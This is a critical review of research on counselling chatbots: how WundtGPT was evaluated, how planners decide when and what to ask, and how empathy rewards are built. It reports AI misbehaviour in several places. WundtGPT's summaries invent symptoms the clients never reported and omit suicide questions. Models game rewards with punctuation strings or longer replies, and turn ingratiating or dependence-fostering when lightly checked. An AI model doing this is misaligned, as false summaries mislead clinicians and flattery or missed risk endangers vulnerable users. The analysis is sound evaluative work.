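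In a printed conversation, WundtGPT talks with an 18-year-old student who is anxious about China's university entrance exam. In six of the nine replies in which it asks her a follow-up question, it writes some form of "I understand". When she reports having almost no hobbies left, for example, it writes that it understands and asks whether the stress has affected her studies. These acknowledgements are thinner than most empathic reflections, and even those showed practically no link with benefit in the review by Elliott and colleagues.

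### The ratings

To test WundtGPT, Ren and colleagues simulated consultations about study, life, work, love, finance and social life. They compared it with GPT-4o, the LLaMA3 model it was built from, and MindChat, another Chinese counselling model. Four licensed psychologists, 30 lay raters and the model Claude 3 Opus scored the conversations on coherence, proactivity, professionalism and effectiveness. These are some of the psychologists' average scores, apparently out of 5.

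| Scenario | Proactivity, WundtGPT | Proactivity, GPT-4o | Professionalism, WundtGPT | Professionalism, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 4.875 | 3.55 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| Life | 4.25 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 3.95 |
| Work | 4.325 | 3.25 | 3.95 | 4.20 |
| Love | 4.125 | 3.125 | 4.225 | 3.75 |
| Finance | 4.575 | 2.625 | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Social life | 4.625 | 3.25 | 4.625 | 3.75 |

WundtGPT had the highest average proactivity score in all six scenarios, among both the psychologists and the lay raters, and Claude gave it 5 every time. But in the study scenario, the psychologists gave it the lowest professionalism score of the four models. The lay raters also rated GPT-4o more effective than WundtGPT in three scenarios and equally effective in a fourth. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that WundtGPT "consistently outperformed its peers" is therefore too strong.

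With four psychologists, one rater scoring one point lower can produce a gap of 0.25, such as the one in professionalism for the study scenario. One rater alone can't produce the gap of 1.3 in proactivity. Ren and colleagues don't report how closely the raters agreed.

None of the four criteria is empathy, although the paper's title calls the model empathetic. Professionalism includes whether the model offers a diagnosis, and effectiveness covers whether it helps psychologists consult and diagnose. The criteria therefore favour a model built to interview and summarise, and a general chatbot would get little credit for comforting the client well.

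The comparison may also have been uneven, because GPT-4o apparently didn't receive WundtGPT's prompt, which requires the model to ask questions. Ren and colleagues don't say whether it did, but in the printed example GPT-4o answers the student's first mention of her exam with seven tips and no question. Giving the same prompt to GPT-4o, and to LLaMA3 before its extra training, would have shown how much of WundtGPT's advantage came from the training and how much from the instructions.

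They also believe that WundtGPT is the first proactive language model designed for mental health. But in their own example, MindChat asks the student something in almost every reply. Not all of its questions are well chosen. For example, it asks about her coping strategies after she says that she isn't good at anything. Still, it also asks what the exam means to her and what else could give her a sense of worth, while WundtGPT mainly checks for symptoms.

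### Symptoms the client never mentioned

Ren and colleagues print two of WundtGPT's conversations, along with the summary it wrote at the end of each. Both summaries include symptoms that the client never reported.

The student says she feels bad whenever she thinks about the exam, has almost no hobbies left, sleeps lightly and takes a long time to fall asleep. She eats normally, and her family and friends comfort her. The summary correctly lists her loss of interest and her sleep problems. It also lists a lack of emotional experience, poor concentration and difficulty making decisions. She said her studies had suffered somewhat, which might point to poor concentration, but none of the model's questions covered this. The summary omits her anxiety, which was the reason she came.

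The other client is a 50-year-old teacher who is going through menopause and feels irritable. She has lost interest in everything, is tired and eats little, but she sleeps well and keeps a regular routine. WundtGPT tells her that menopause is affecting her marriage, which she hasn't mentioned. Its summary leaves out her irritability and adds unstable relationships and "psychomotor agitation and retardation", meaning restless and slowed movement. WundtGPT gives both her and the student a risk index of 2.

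The clients' ages and occupations don't appear in the printed exchanges either, but they presumably came from an intake that Ren and colleagues left out. The added symptoms are harder to excuse. Poor concentration, indecision and psychomotor changes all count towards a diagnosis of depression under the standard criteria, so a psychologist who trusted these summaries would think both clients were closer to that diagnosis than what they said would justify.

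The training data is a likely cause. According to Yao and colleagues, the psychiatrists who wrote D4's summaries worked from both the conversation and the profile that the actor was playing, so a symptom could enter the summary without anyone mentioning it in the conversation. Because WundtGPT had only the conversation, fine-tuning would have trained it to add plausible symptoms.

One of Yao and colleagues' results fits this explanation. Their best classifier scored 0.80 out of 1 at separating depressed from non-depressed cases when it used the conversations, and 0.92 when it used the summaries. They conclude that the summaries extract the vital information, but some of that information may never have been in the conversations. A developer could remove this cause by having clinicians write the summaries from the conversations alone.

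The invented symptoms don't seem to have lowered WundtGPT's ratings much, unless the psychologists rated different conversations from the printed ones. They gave it 4.35 and 4.24 for effectiveness in the two scenarios. Claude 3 Opus's evaluation described the closing summary as comprehensive and WundtGPT as "fully capable of performing real psychological consultation work".

### Diagnosis and safety

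Ren and colleagues are inconsistent about whether WundtGPT diagnoses. In the prompt, they tell it to provide a clear diagnosis, and when explaining their choice between empathy and questions, they describe its purpose as preliminary diagnosis. In the limitations section, they write that it will avoid diagnostic conclusions to reduce risk and will instead produce a symptom summary for psychologists. Apart from the risk index, the printed outputs are closer to the description in the limitations section.

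This kind of summary is reasonably safe if a psychologist reads it and questions the client again. But WundtGPT is also meant for people who are reluctant to see a psychologist, and in the printed conversations the summary is the model's last message. A client who reads that she has psychomotor retardation and a risk of 2 out of 5 may have nobody to tell her that the model made up the symptom and never defined the risk score.

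The most serious gap is in asking about suicide. The prompt requires WundtGPT to ask about past attempts, but it doesn't ask about suicide at all in either printed conversation. It may have learned to omit the question from D4, where doctors raised the subject more often with severely depressed patients. If so, it is most likely to omit it when a client seems only mildly unwell and hasn't mentioned suicide, which is when nothing else in the conversation would reveal the danger. Ren and colleagues report no test with a suicidal client, so their results don't show whether WundtGPT would ask about a plan, move on to the next item on its list or advise the client to relax.

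## Teaching a model when to ask and what to ask

WundtGPT asks questions because its prompt lists 12 things to find out. A list specifies what to ask, but not when to ask it or how to handle an unexpected answer. Developers have since tried adding a planning step that makes these decisions before the model writes its reply.

### Why chat models advise

By default, chatbots have mostly given advice. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave the same scripted client messages to 17 licensed therapists and to the May 2024 versions of popular chatbots. On average, the therapists asked the client to elaborate 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. The chatbots also used more than three times as many words.

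Ordinary training encourages models to give advice instead of asking questions. Raters usually compare single replies, and a question looks like a delay next to a reply with five tips. The question helps only once the client has answered, which the rater never sees. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes judging a reply by what happens one turn later. On question-answering tasks, training on these judgments worked better than training on the usual ones, and it also helped models learn when a question was unnecessary. Still, *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that language models rarely ask clarifying questions in practice.

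Current models prompted to act as therapists behave very differently from human clinicians. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra write the therapist's next turn at each point in recorded therapy sessions. The models asked for information in 64% of turns, compared with 27% for the clinicians, and reflected or validated what the client had said in 18%, compared with 57%. When the models ran whole sessions with a simulated client, they asked for information in 46% of turns and reflected or validated in 45%.

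The prompt partly explains the difference between the models and the clinicians. It told the models to "go deep" and to do only one thing per turn, so a model that asked a question was not supposed to reflect too. But the clinicians seldom combined the two either, averaging 1.17 kinds of move per turn, so the one-thing rule can't explain most of the difference. It is therefore fairly easy to get a current model to ask questions, but harder to get it to ask them at useful moments.

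### Kinds of question

A counsellor's question can gather a fact, open up a subject or test a belief. Its wording affects how the client can reply. Suppose a client has stopped answering his friends' messages because he thinks they are tired of him.

- An *open* question lets him choose what to talk about: "What have things been like since you stopped answering?"
- A *closed* question asks for a short, definite answer: "When did you last see one of them?"
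- A *Socratic* question helps him examine the belief himself: "What have they said or done that makes you think they're tired of you?"
- A *leading* question contains the answer it expects: "You must feel rejected by them, don't you?"

Open questions are usually better for exploring a problem, but if a client may be suicidal, the counsellor needs a definite answer and should ask a closed question. Socratic questions easily become leading when the counsellor has already decided what the client ought to conclude. For example, a counsellor who asks "Isn't it possible that they're just busy?" is really reassuring the client.

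### Deciding when to ask

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PsyAdvisor*, used a second, smaller model to decide when to ask questions. They began with 3,865 Chinese counselling conversations, most of which CPsyCoun had rebuilt from case reports. They kept conversations of more than ten turns in which the counsellor asked questions, and removed those that depended on silences or facial expressions. The remaining 2,001 conversations, averaging 16 turns, form the ProPsyC dataset.

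Psychologists then reviewed early work by another model, GLM-4, and corrected its instructions, after which it labelled most of the counsellors' lines with one of 12 strategies. Four of the strategies are proactive: asking about thoughts and feelings, asking about facts, inviting the client to try something new, and inviting a new perspective. The other eight, such as comforting, restating and explaining, are passive. GLM-4 also labelled each client reaction as positive or negative and wrote a reason for each of the counsellors' choices.

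With these labels, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model of three billion parameters to act as the planner. Its loss has two parts:

L = L_strategy + λ × L_reason

Both parts are ordinary fine-tuning losses, one for the counsellor's strategy and one for the written reason, and λ sets how much the reasons count. In use, the planner reads the conversation at each turn, picks a strategy and writes a line of advice, and then a larger model writes the reply to the client. The larger model needs no retraining, so a developer can swap it for a newer one.

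The planner agreed with experts 85% of the time on whether to be proactive or passive, up from 60% before fine-tuning. It picked the same one of the 12 strategies as the experts only 37% of the time. A planner that always chose to ask about thoughts and feelings might do nearly as well, because that strategy makes up 30% of the labels in ProPsyC.

When Hu and colleagues added the planner to GPT-4o, the share of proactive strategies in its replies rose from 20.8% to 58.7%. This is close to the 53.8% in ProPsyC, so the planner reproduced the pattern in its training data, which the researchers had selected for containing questions. The share of strategies counted as "fit" rose from 55.5% to 82.4%, which they take as evidence that the questions were well timed.

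The "fit" score can't support that conclusion. GPT-4o and GLM-4 simulated the clients, and a strategy counted as fit if the client's next message was classed as a positive reaction. One positive reaction is "giving information", which includes simply answering the question and makes up 55% of all client reactions in ProPsyC. A model that asks more questions gets more answers, so its score can rise even if it asks every question at the wrong moment.

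Hopelessness, disagreement and confusion all count as negative. If a good question leads a client to admit for the first time that they can't bear to show weakness, the question is scored as a mistake.

Like the synthetic clients in Du and colleagues' corpus, these clients were too cooperative, so Hu and colleagues had to instruct them to be defensive. A fairer test of timing would have the same model ask questions as often, but at random points. If the score rose by the same amount, the planner's timing would have added nothing to the score.

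Human raters also preferred GPT-4o with the planner. Three psychology graduate students played clients and scored the replies, and a senior counsellor settled disagreements. Effectiveness rose from 1.31 to 1.90 out of 2, coherence from 1.08 to 1.79 out of 2, and professionalism from 2.48 to 2.61 out of 3. But the raters knew when the planner was on, and the criteria for effectiveness and coherence changed when it was. With the planner on, a reply earned full marks for effectiveness if the model followed the planner's advice and the rater, playing the client, responded well. Professionalism, whose criteria stayed the same, improved least.

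### Choosing the kind of question

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Socratic Inquiry*, object that PsyAdvisor's written reasons justify choices that a counsellor had already made. Their Socratic Inquiry Framework plans an intention before the model writes anything. It first picks one of ten strategies, such as asking, reflecting a feeling or making a suggestion. It then picks a Socratic method:

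- definition, which asks what the client means by a word such as "always"
- counter-questioning, which tests a distorted belief
- maieutics, which draws alternatives out of a client who is unsure
- dialectics, which sets conflicting evidence side by side
- counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would happen if things were different

There is also a category for anything else. A seven-billion-parameter model receives both choices and writes the reply. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 17,981 machine-written questions, which they had filtered for qualities such as empathy, guidance and relevance.

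In one printed conversation, a client keeps doing favours for two older colleagues and finds it exhausting. An ordinary counselling model advises the client to think, "My needs are equally important". The framework's model asks what refusing people means to the client, who answers that it means being disliked or not being good enough. The client can then work on that belief, which the advice would probably have left hidden.

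Zhang and colleagues scored each reply on how far it opened a purposeful question about the client's thinking. In longer conversations with a simulated client, the planner raised the score from 0.56 to 0.97 out of 1. In ratings by eight graduate students and a senior counsellor, the gains were much smaller. Professionalism rose by 0.15 to 2.79 out of 3, authenticity by 0.13 to 2.82 out of 3, and coverage of the client's problem by 0.02 to 1.90 out of 2.

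There is little evidence that the framework learned when to ask. Its planner chose the right strategy 72% of the time, but "question" makes up 65% of the labels in its source data, so a planner that always asked would do nearly as well. When Zhang and colleagues removed the strategy step, the questioning score fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. The planner picked the right Socratic method 49% of the time, which is well above chance for six options.

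### Asking about what is missing

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *PsyProbe*, take a different approach and keep a running record of what the client has said. It has six slots: the present problem, what triggered it, what keeps it going, long-standing vulnerabilities, strengths and support, and the effect on daily life. After each message, the system updates the slots and scores how much is missing from each:

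gap = min(1, 0.40m + 0.45e + 0.20p + 0.15u)

Here m is 1 if the slot is empty, e is 1 if the evidence for it is weak, p is 1 if the entry's source is weak, and u is 1 if the latest message added nothing to it. Each is otherwise 0. An empty slot would normally meet all four conditions, which gives 1.20, capped at 1. A slot with good evidence from an earlier message scores only 0.15.

The system drafts questions for the slots with the largest gaps. A final check removes or replaces any question that repeats an earlier one or doesn't fit what the client just said. The system mostly holds back questions about strengths, because they can turn the conversation towards solutions too early.

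Park and colleagues tested PsyProbe on 27 people, who each discussed one of their own concerns in three sessions of up to 20 minutes. One session was with GPT-4o, one with PsyProbe (which also ran on GPT-4o) and one with a certified human counsellor, in random order.

| Measure | GPT-4o | PsyProbe | Human counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of utterances that were questions | 26% | 82% | 83% |
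| Participants' wish to continue (0–2) | 0.33 | 1.19 | 1.59 |
| Participants' rating of empathy (1–5) | 3.77 | 3.84 | 4.52 |
| Understanding of the core issue (1–5) | 1.15 | 3.37 | not rated |
| Quality of questions (0–2) | 0.95 | 1.44 | not rated |

This is stronger evidence than the tests of the other two systems, because the participants brought real concerns and judged whether they wanted to continue. However, a single counsellor supplied the last two ratings. The prompt for plain GPT-4o focused on empathy and acceptance, so part of PsyProbe's advantage might disappear if GPT-4o were told to ask more questions. Asking more questions also barely improved perceived empathy.

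PsyProbe asked questions as often as the counsellor did, but about different things. Park and colleagues print one participant's conversations with GPT-4o, PsyProbe and the counsellor. The participant was anxious about finding work. GPT-4o suggested keeping a journal and going for walks. PsyProbe asked about triggers, past anxiety, recurring patterns and effects on daily life, and mostly got vague answers. When the counsellor heard that the participant was studying accounting, they asked what the participant's original degree was. It was in engineering, and the participant was starting again from the basics to get into finance, a childhood ambition. PsyProbe never found this out. The counsellor did so by following up the previous answer, which a system that looks for empty slots can easily fail to do.

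There is also no agreed rate at which a good counsellor asks questions. Baldo and colleagues found a rate of 27% in recorded sessions of cognitive and behavioural therapy. The rate was 65% in the source data for the Socratic framework, and Park and colleagues' counsellor reached 83% in short typed sessions. These studies define and count questions differently, but their settings differ too. Someone meeting a client for 20 minutes has more to find out than a therapist in the middle of a course of treatment. A model trained to ask questions at a fixed rate is therefore likely to ask too many or too few in many conversations.

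### One conversation, three ways

Suppose a man writes that he lost his job in May, that he has been shouting at his children ever since, and that they would be better off with a different father.

A model that only gives advice tells the man that losing a job is stressful and that every parent shouts sometimes. It then suggests a walk before dinner, a regular bedtime and an apology to the children. He thanks it and leaves. Some of the advice may be sensible, but the model hasn't found out what he meant about a different father. *TherapyGym* (2026) gives a milder example, in which a model reassured a client that snapping didn't mean being out of control. After training on indicators of skill in cognitive therapy, the model asked what had happened when the client's project went off track.

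A model following a checklist asks how long he has felt this way, and he says since May. It asks about sleep, and he says he wakes at four in the morning. It then asks about appetite, concentration and mental illness in the family, and he answers each question in a few words. A clinician could use some of these facts, but the model doesn't ask what he thinks about when he wakes, or follow up on the remark he made about the children five questions earlier.

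A well-timed question follows up on that remark. The model says that he sounds ashamed of the shouting, and asks what was happening the last time he thought his children would be better off without him. He writes that his daughter flinched when he raised his voice, and that he sat in the car for an hour afterwards. The model acknowledges how bad that hour must have been and asks, "When you were in the car, were you thinking about killing yourself?" He says no, but adds that he thought about driving away and not coming back. The model can now ask whether he still feels like that tonight and who is with him.

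The sleep question can come later, when his answer will mean more. A Socratic question about whether shouting makes him a bad father can also wait, because it would have sounded like an argument if asked right after his first message.

### How questioning fails, and how to spot it

A model interrogates a client when it asks one question after another and gives nothing back. Reviewers can start by dividing the number of reflections by the number of questions, a common measure in motivational interviewing, which is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) includes this ratio among its key metrics. If we treat Baldo and colleagues' categories as rough equivalents, their clinicians made about two reflections for every question, while the models continuing the same sessions made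 about 0.3.

The ratio is easy to inflate because a hurried reviewer might count every "I understand" as a reflection. A better check is to cover the client's answer and read the model's next question. If the question would make sense whatever the client had said, the model is working through a list. The proportion of open questions is a less useful measure. The system in *MIThinker* (2026) asked a smaller proportion of open questions than some competing models, which brought it closer to human counsellors in high-quality sessions.

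Baldo and colleagues reduced the excess questions without retraining. They turned their ten kinds of therapeutic move into tools and required the model to choose at least one before each reply. In the recorded sessions, this cut questions from 64% of turns to 44% and doubled reflections to 36%. Putting the same list in the prompt had little effect. The tools moved the models closer to the human mix, though the researchers don't claim that this mix is better for clients.

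Some questions suggest symptoms to the client. Hu and colleagues cite "Do you feel good for nothing?" as an example of poor questioning, and a client in low spirits may well say yes. Asking about the same thing again can have a similar effect. PsyProbe's anxious participant said that daily life was not much affected. When the system later asked whether frustration with studying affected other activities, the participant said that it did to some extent, but added that there weren't many other activities. The participant may have been describing a real effect or just going along with the question.

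To catch this, a reviewer should trace every symptom in the model's summary back to the message where it first appears. If the model mentioned it first and the client only agreed, the symptom needs a follow-up, such as a request for a recent example. The model can name symptoms, as every screening form does, but its wording shouldn't assume the answer.

Questions about trauma can do harm when nobody is there to help afterwards. A person who describes an assault to an app at one in the morning may then close it and be alone with the memory. PsyProbe's gap score doesn't distinguish between a client who hasn't mentioned the past and one who doesn't want to discuss it. In both cases the slot for long-standing vulnerabilities stays empty, and the high score makes another question about them more likely. *Move by Move* prompted models to explore underlying emotions and never to end the session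 themselves, whereas a human counsellor would leave time at the end for the client to recover.

A reviewer should find the most painful thing the client disclosed in the transcript and check what the model did before and after it. The model should have made clear beforehand that the client could decline to answer. Once the client had disclosed it, the model should have slowed down, brought the conversation back to the present and asked who the client could turn to. If it moved straight on to another topic, or the conversation stopped there, the questioning went too far.

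The most dangerous failure is not asking about suicide when a client may be at risk. Zhang and colleagues give a labelled example in which a client says they will end their life if they are laid off. The counsellor's reply reflects the client's worry and wish to support a family, but doesn't ask about suicide. A planner trained on such labels learns to answer a suicide threat with a reflection. PsyProbe has no slot for suicide risk, so failing to ask about it leaves no gap in its record. Hu and colleagues' safety score penalises a reply that encourages suicide but not one that ignores the risk, which may be why every model they tested received full marks.

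Searching transcripts for the word "suicide" will miss many of these cases. Clients often hint instead, by saying that they are a burden, that there is no way out or that everyone would be better off. The reviewer should mark each hint and check whether the model's next reply asks plainly about suicide. A question about whether things have been difficult lately doesn't count, and neither does a helpline number with no question. Reviewers can use VERA-MH, a ready-made rubric for judging how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had licensed clinicians use it to rate simulated conversations independently, then checked how well they agreed with one another and with a model judge.

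## Building a reward for empathy

A planner such as PsyAdvisor's only chooses a strategy; a reward grades the reply that the model then writes. WundtGPT took its standard of empathy from tags on existing answers, whereas a separate reward model can rate new replies as the model writes them during training.

### Who judges, what they judge and how the scores combine

Clients are the best judges of perceived empathy, but training takes thousands of ratings, and a developer can't ask people in distress to rate every draft. Clinicians can judge technique, but they are expensive. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, paid two therapists $1,500 each to check a few hundred replies and comparisons. At that rate, having one therapist judge all 36,000 pairs in their dataset would have cost roughly $100,000. Developers therefore get most of their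 ratings from language models. A model judge grades replies against written criteria, while a simulated client plays a person in distress and outputs a score for that person's mood.

A judge can rate a single reply, the change a reply causes in the client, or a whole conversation. Single replies are the easiest to rate because the model can write several answers to the same message for the judge to compare. The client's state at the end of a conversation is closer to what a counsellor cares about, but a single score for the whole conversation doesn't show which replies helped.

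Most rewards cover several qualities, so the developer also has to decide how to combine the scores. An average lets a strong score make up for a weak one. Other methods give the weakest score more influence, subtract a penalty or change the weights during the conversation.

Training then uses the reward in much the same way, whatever its source. In a common method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes a group of replies to the same message. Training makes replies that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. If four replies score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so the fourth becomes more probable, the first two become less probable and the third stays about the same. The reward therefore has to rank the replies in a group correctly. If it doesn't measure some quality, such as whether a reply checks on safety,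 any improvement in that quality is incidental.

### Learning from pairs of replies

Most people find it easier to choose the better of two replies than to give each a score. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical method for turning such choices into scores, assumes that

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies and σ is the same function as in KTO, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To train a reward model, the developer minimises

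L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

over many pairs in which a judge has chosen one reply.

A woman whose mother died in March says her colleagues keep telling her how well she is coping. One reply asks what it is like to hear that, and the other says it must be a comfort that people see her strength. A therapist prefers the question, but the untrained reward model scores it 1.2 and the comforting reply 1.7. The model's probability for the therapist's choice is therefore σ(1.2 − 1.7) = 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. After training, the question scores 2.0 and the comforting reply 0.5, so the probability rises to σ(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

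The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both would change neither. A high score therefore means that a reply is probably better than the kind of reply it was compared with, not that it is good.

Zhang, Eack and Chen built *PsychoCounsel-Preference* for this kind of training. They collected 26,483 client messages from public counselling datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, answer each one as a therapist. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, which the researchers had written with professors of social work and psychiatry. The four basic principles are empathy, relevance to the client's situation, clarity, and avoidance of harm. The other three concern whether the reply helps clients explore their thoughts, supports their confidence in their own decisions, and suits their readiness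 to change. The researchers averaged the seven scores and kept pairs of replies whose averages differed by at least one point. In the published version, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2026) call the dataset PsyCoPref.

Averaging scores is risky for a principle such as avoiding harm. A reply that scores 1 for avoiding harm and 5 for everything else averages 4.43, so it would enter the dataset as the better reply if it were paired with a dull but safe one that scores 3 throughout.

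GPT-4o therefore chose the preferred replies, and the therapists only checked them. On 200 pairs, the two therapists agreed with each other 174 times. One agreed with GPT-4o's labels 184 times and the other 170 times. This agreement is good, but the pairs were fairly easy because they excluded near-ties.

The reward model trained on these pairs picked GPT-4o's preferred reply in 97.8% of test pairs, compared with 57.9% for a general reward model of the same size. But the therapists matched GPT-4o's labels only 88.5% of the time, so the reward model must have learned some preferences that they don't share.

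Zhang, Eack and Chen then used the reward model to train a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The Llama model wrote eight replies to each message, and the reward model picked the best and worst. The researchers trained the Llama model on these pairs and repeated the process. The finished model's replies beat GPT-4o's in 87% of comparisons, up from 29% before training. When both models had to write replies of similar length, the figure fell to 77%, so some of the advantage came from writing longer replies.

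GPT-4o was the labeller, the opponent and the judge in this test, but the therapists' comparisons make the result more credible. The therapists agreed with GPT-4o in 82.5% of 200 cases and clearly preferred the trained model overall, though they found its replies less clear when their length was not limited.

The paper's printed example is less reassuring. A client has become afraid that relatives will kill her and that strangers are poisoning her food. She knows the fears are illogical but can't shake them, and she suspects something more than anxiety. The winning reply acknowledges her distress at length, asks about her other symptoms and offers to look for triggers. GPT-4o's reply does much the same with less warmth. Neither suggests that she see a doctor, though such fears can be an early sign of psychosis. None of the seven principles covers whether a client needs assessment, so this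 omission did not count against the winning reply. The researchers do intend the replies as drafts for therapists to review before any client sees them.

### Scoring the wording of a reply

Before current chatbots, developers often used small classifiers as rewards. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes PARTNER, a system trained to rewrite posts on peer-support sites to show more empathy. Its reward came largely from classifiers that rated the empathy in the text. PARTNER improved empathy over 35% more than the comparison methods, and experts in clinical psychology preferred its rewrites. It was also the only method that didn't make already highly empathetic posts worse.

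A classifier of this kind scores the words but can't measure whether they helped anyone. Some developers add other measures so that empty text is less likely to score well. In *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, Zhang and Ive (2025) trained GPT-2, a small, old model, to write a therapist's reply and label its emotion. They combined scores for text quality, emotion, relevance, empathetic content and sentiment, because a model rewarded only for emotion could produce strings of punctuation that count as neutral.

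The parts of their reward did not improve equally. The accuracy of the model's emotion labels rose from 67.0% to 99.3%, while the overlap between its wording and the therapists' rose only from 0.002 to 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Low overlap is normal in conversation because there are many good ways to reply, but the near-perfect emotion score is only weak evidence that the replies are good. Developers who use a combined reward should check each part separately, because the total can rise when only the easiest part to improve gets better.

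### Rewarding a simulated client's mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) replaces the grader with a simulated client. Each client has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting reassurance without asking for it. After each reply, the model playing the client reasons about how the reply would affect that person, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and writes the next message. The conversation ends when the client's goal is met, when the score falls to zero or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

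The researchers call these rewards "verifiable", a term from training models on mathematics, where a program can check an answer. Here the simulator records reasons for each change in mood, which a developer can read, but nothing outside the simulator can confirm that a real person would have felt that way.

Training had a large effect in the simulated setting. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters went from 13.3 to 79.2 on the Sentient Benchmark, which uses the same kind of client, and the share of conversations that ended very badly fell from 76% to 9%. Its score was about the same as the 79.9 of the GPT-4o version tested. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the clients in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned what works on DeepSeek-V3 in particular. In conversations about everyday matters, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, still well below GPT-4o's 80.9.

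The best version wrote out its thinking before each reply and became better at identifying the client's feelings and unmet needs. The version without this step scored 61.7 and instead became better at proposing solutions.

Wang, Ma and colleagues found that training with a more difficult synthetic client produced a worse model, even though synthetic clients are usually too cooperative. The difficult client revealed less and accepted the model's approach 33% of the time instead of 52%. Training with it lowered the score from 79.2 to 66.4, and from 61.7 to 19.8 without the thinking step. The models trained this way did worse even when tested on difficult clients. This is likely because a weak model almost never satisfies such a client, so it gets few high scores to learn from. A developer could start with easier clients and make them harder as the model improves, though the paper doesn't test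 this.

During training, the model praised clients more and used what the researchers call deep empathy about eight times as often, while advice stayed rare. The increase in deep empathy may not be an improvement, because the category includes stories from the supporter's own life, which a language model can only invent. The prompt may have encouraged this by casting the model as a friend who should improve the client's mood or bring the two of them closer. A counsellor has other aims, and may need to say something that leaves the client feeling worse for more than ten turns.

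### PERM: combining several viewpoints

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, argue that judging only the reply produces stock phrases, and that judging only the client's reaction produces replies aimed at pleasing the client. They based their reward on Barrett-Lennard's empathy cycle, with a score for each of its three steps:

- *Resonance* is how well the model understands what the client feels, why, and what the client needs. The model writes an analysis before its reply, and the judge scores this analysis.
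- *Expression* is how well the reply conveys that understanding, without stock phrases.
- *Reception* is how the client would probably take the reply. The judge imagines being the client.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each score from 1 to 5, which is then converted to a scale from 0 to 1. PERM combines the three with a harmonic mean:

r_emp = 3 / (1/r_res + 1/r_exp + 1/r_rec)

The same judge also acts as a *bystander*, who ignores feelings and scores whether the reply is useful, clear, concise, neutral and accurate. This score, B, also runs from 0 to 1, and the total reward is

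r = r_emp + λ(B − 1)

with λ = 0.5. A perfect bystander score leaves the reward unchanged, and anything lower reduces it.

Suppose a model understands a client well (resonance 0.8) and writes skilfully (expression 1.0), but its reply would not move the client (reception 0.4). The harmonic mean of these scores is 3/(1.25 + 1 + 2.5) = 0.63, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.73. If the bystander score is 0.7, the penalty is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15 and the reward is 0.63 − 0.15 = 0.48.

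The harmonic mean also increases most when the weakest score improves. Raising reception from 0.4 to 0.6 would increase r_emp from 0.63 to 0.77, while raising resonance from 0.8 to 1.0 would increase it only to 0.67. With an arithmetic mean, the two improvements would count equally.

PERM follows Barrett-Lennard's theory more loosely than its names suggest. The written analysis is itself model output and may not reflect how the model produces the reply. Barrett-Lennard's third step, reception, happens in the client, but the judge scores it before any client has read the reply. The criteria give the top reception score to a reply that would leave the client grateful, perhaps tearful, and eager to continue. A person who feels understood might react this way, but so might someone who is becoming dependent on the app.

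The researchers trained the models on 3,000 opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues, a public set of conversations about emotional situations. GPT-4o first added details about the speakers. Training took under six hours on four graphics processors, and the judge's fees came to less than $30. The researchers then tested the models on EQ-Bench3, in which a language model grades replies to difficult social situations.

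| Training of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model | EQ-Bench3 score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1 |
| Fine-tuning on human replies | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's replies | 58.8 |
| PARTNER's type of reward | 59.7 |
| RLVER | 61.8 |
| General reward model | 62.3 |
| PERM | 66.6 |

The human replies hurt performance the most, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute to their uneven quality. They are also mostly short remarks from casual conversation, which are poor examples for a test that requires analysis and role-play. A reward like PARTNER's made the model's replies warmer without raising the overall score, as one would expect from a reward for wording.

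The researchers removed each part of PERM in turn to measure its contribution. Without resonance, the score fell from 66.6 to 62.3, the same as with the general reward model. Without reception it was 65.6, and without expression 66.2. PERM's advantage therefore depends heavily on resonance, the part that grades the model's analysis. This suits EQ-Bench3, where the model typically has to describe what it and the other person are thinking and feeling, but a client in a chat might never see such an analysis.

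The small effect of expression may be due to a mismatch in what the judge was given to score. According to the formulas, the judge scores expression from the reply, but the prompt printed in the paper gives it the analysis instead. If the researchers used that prompt in training, the PERM experiments did not properly test a reward for expression.

Removing the bystander raised warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered practical skill, meaning the ability to balance emotional understanding with useful guidance, from 13.4 to 12.5. In the training records, replies became ingratiating when the bystander had little or no influence. The exact weight, λ, seems less important, since values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 gave overall scores of 66.2, 66.6 and 66.4. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

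Sixty-eight people also compared replies without knowing which model wrote them. For empathy, they preferred PERM over the general reward model 66.7% of the time on EQ-Bench3 situations. On messages from EmpatheticDialogues, which are closer to what people write to a chatbot, the two tied at 50.0%, give or take about ten points. When asked which reply to these messages would handle the situation better, they still preferred PERM 61.1% of the time. These people were judging replies to somebody else, so the study doesn't measure whether clients felt understood.

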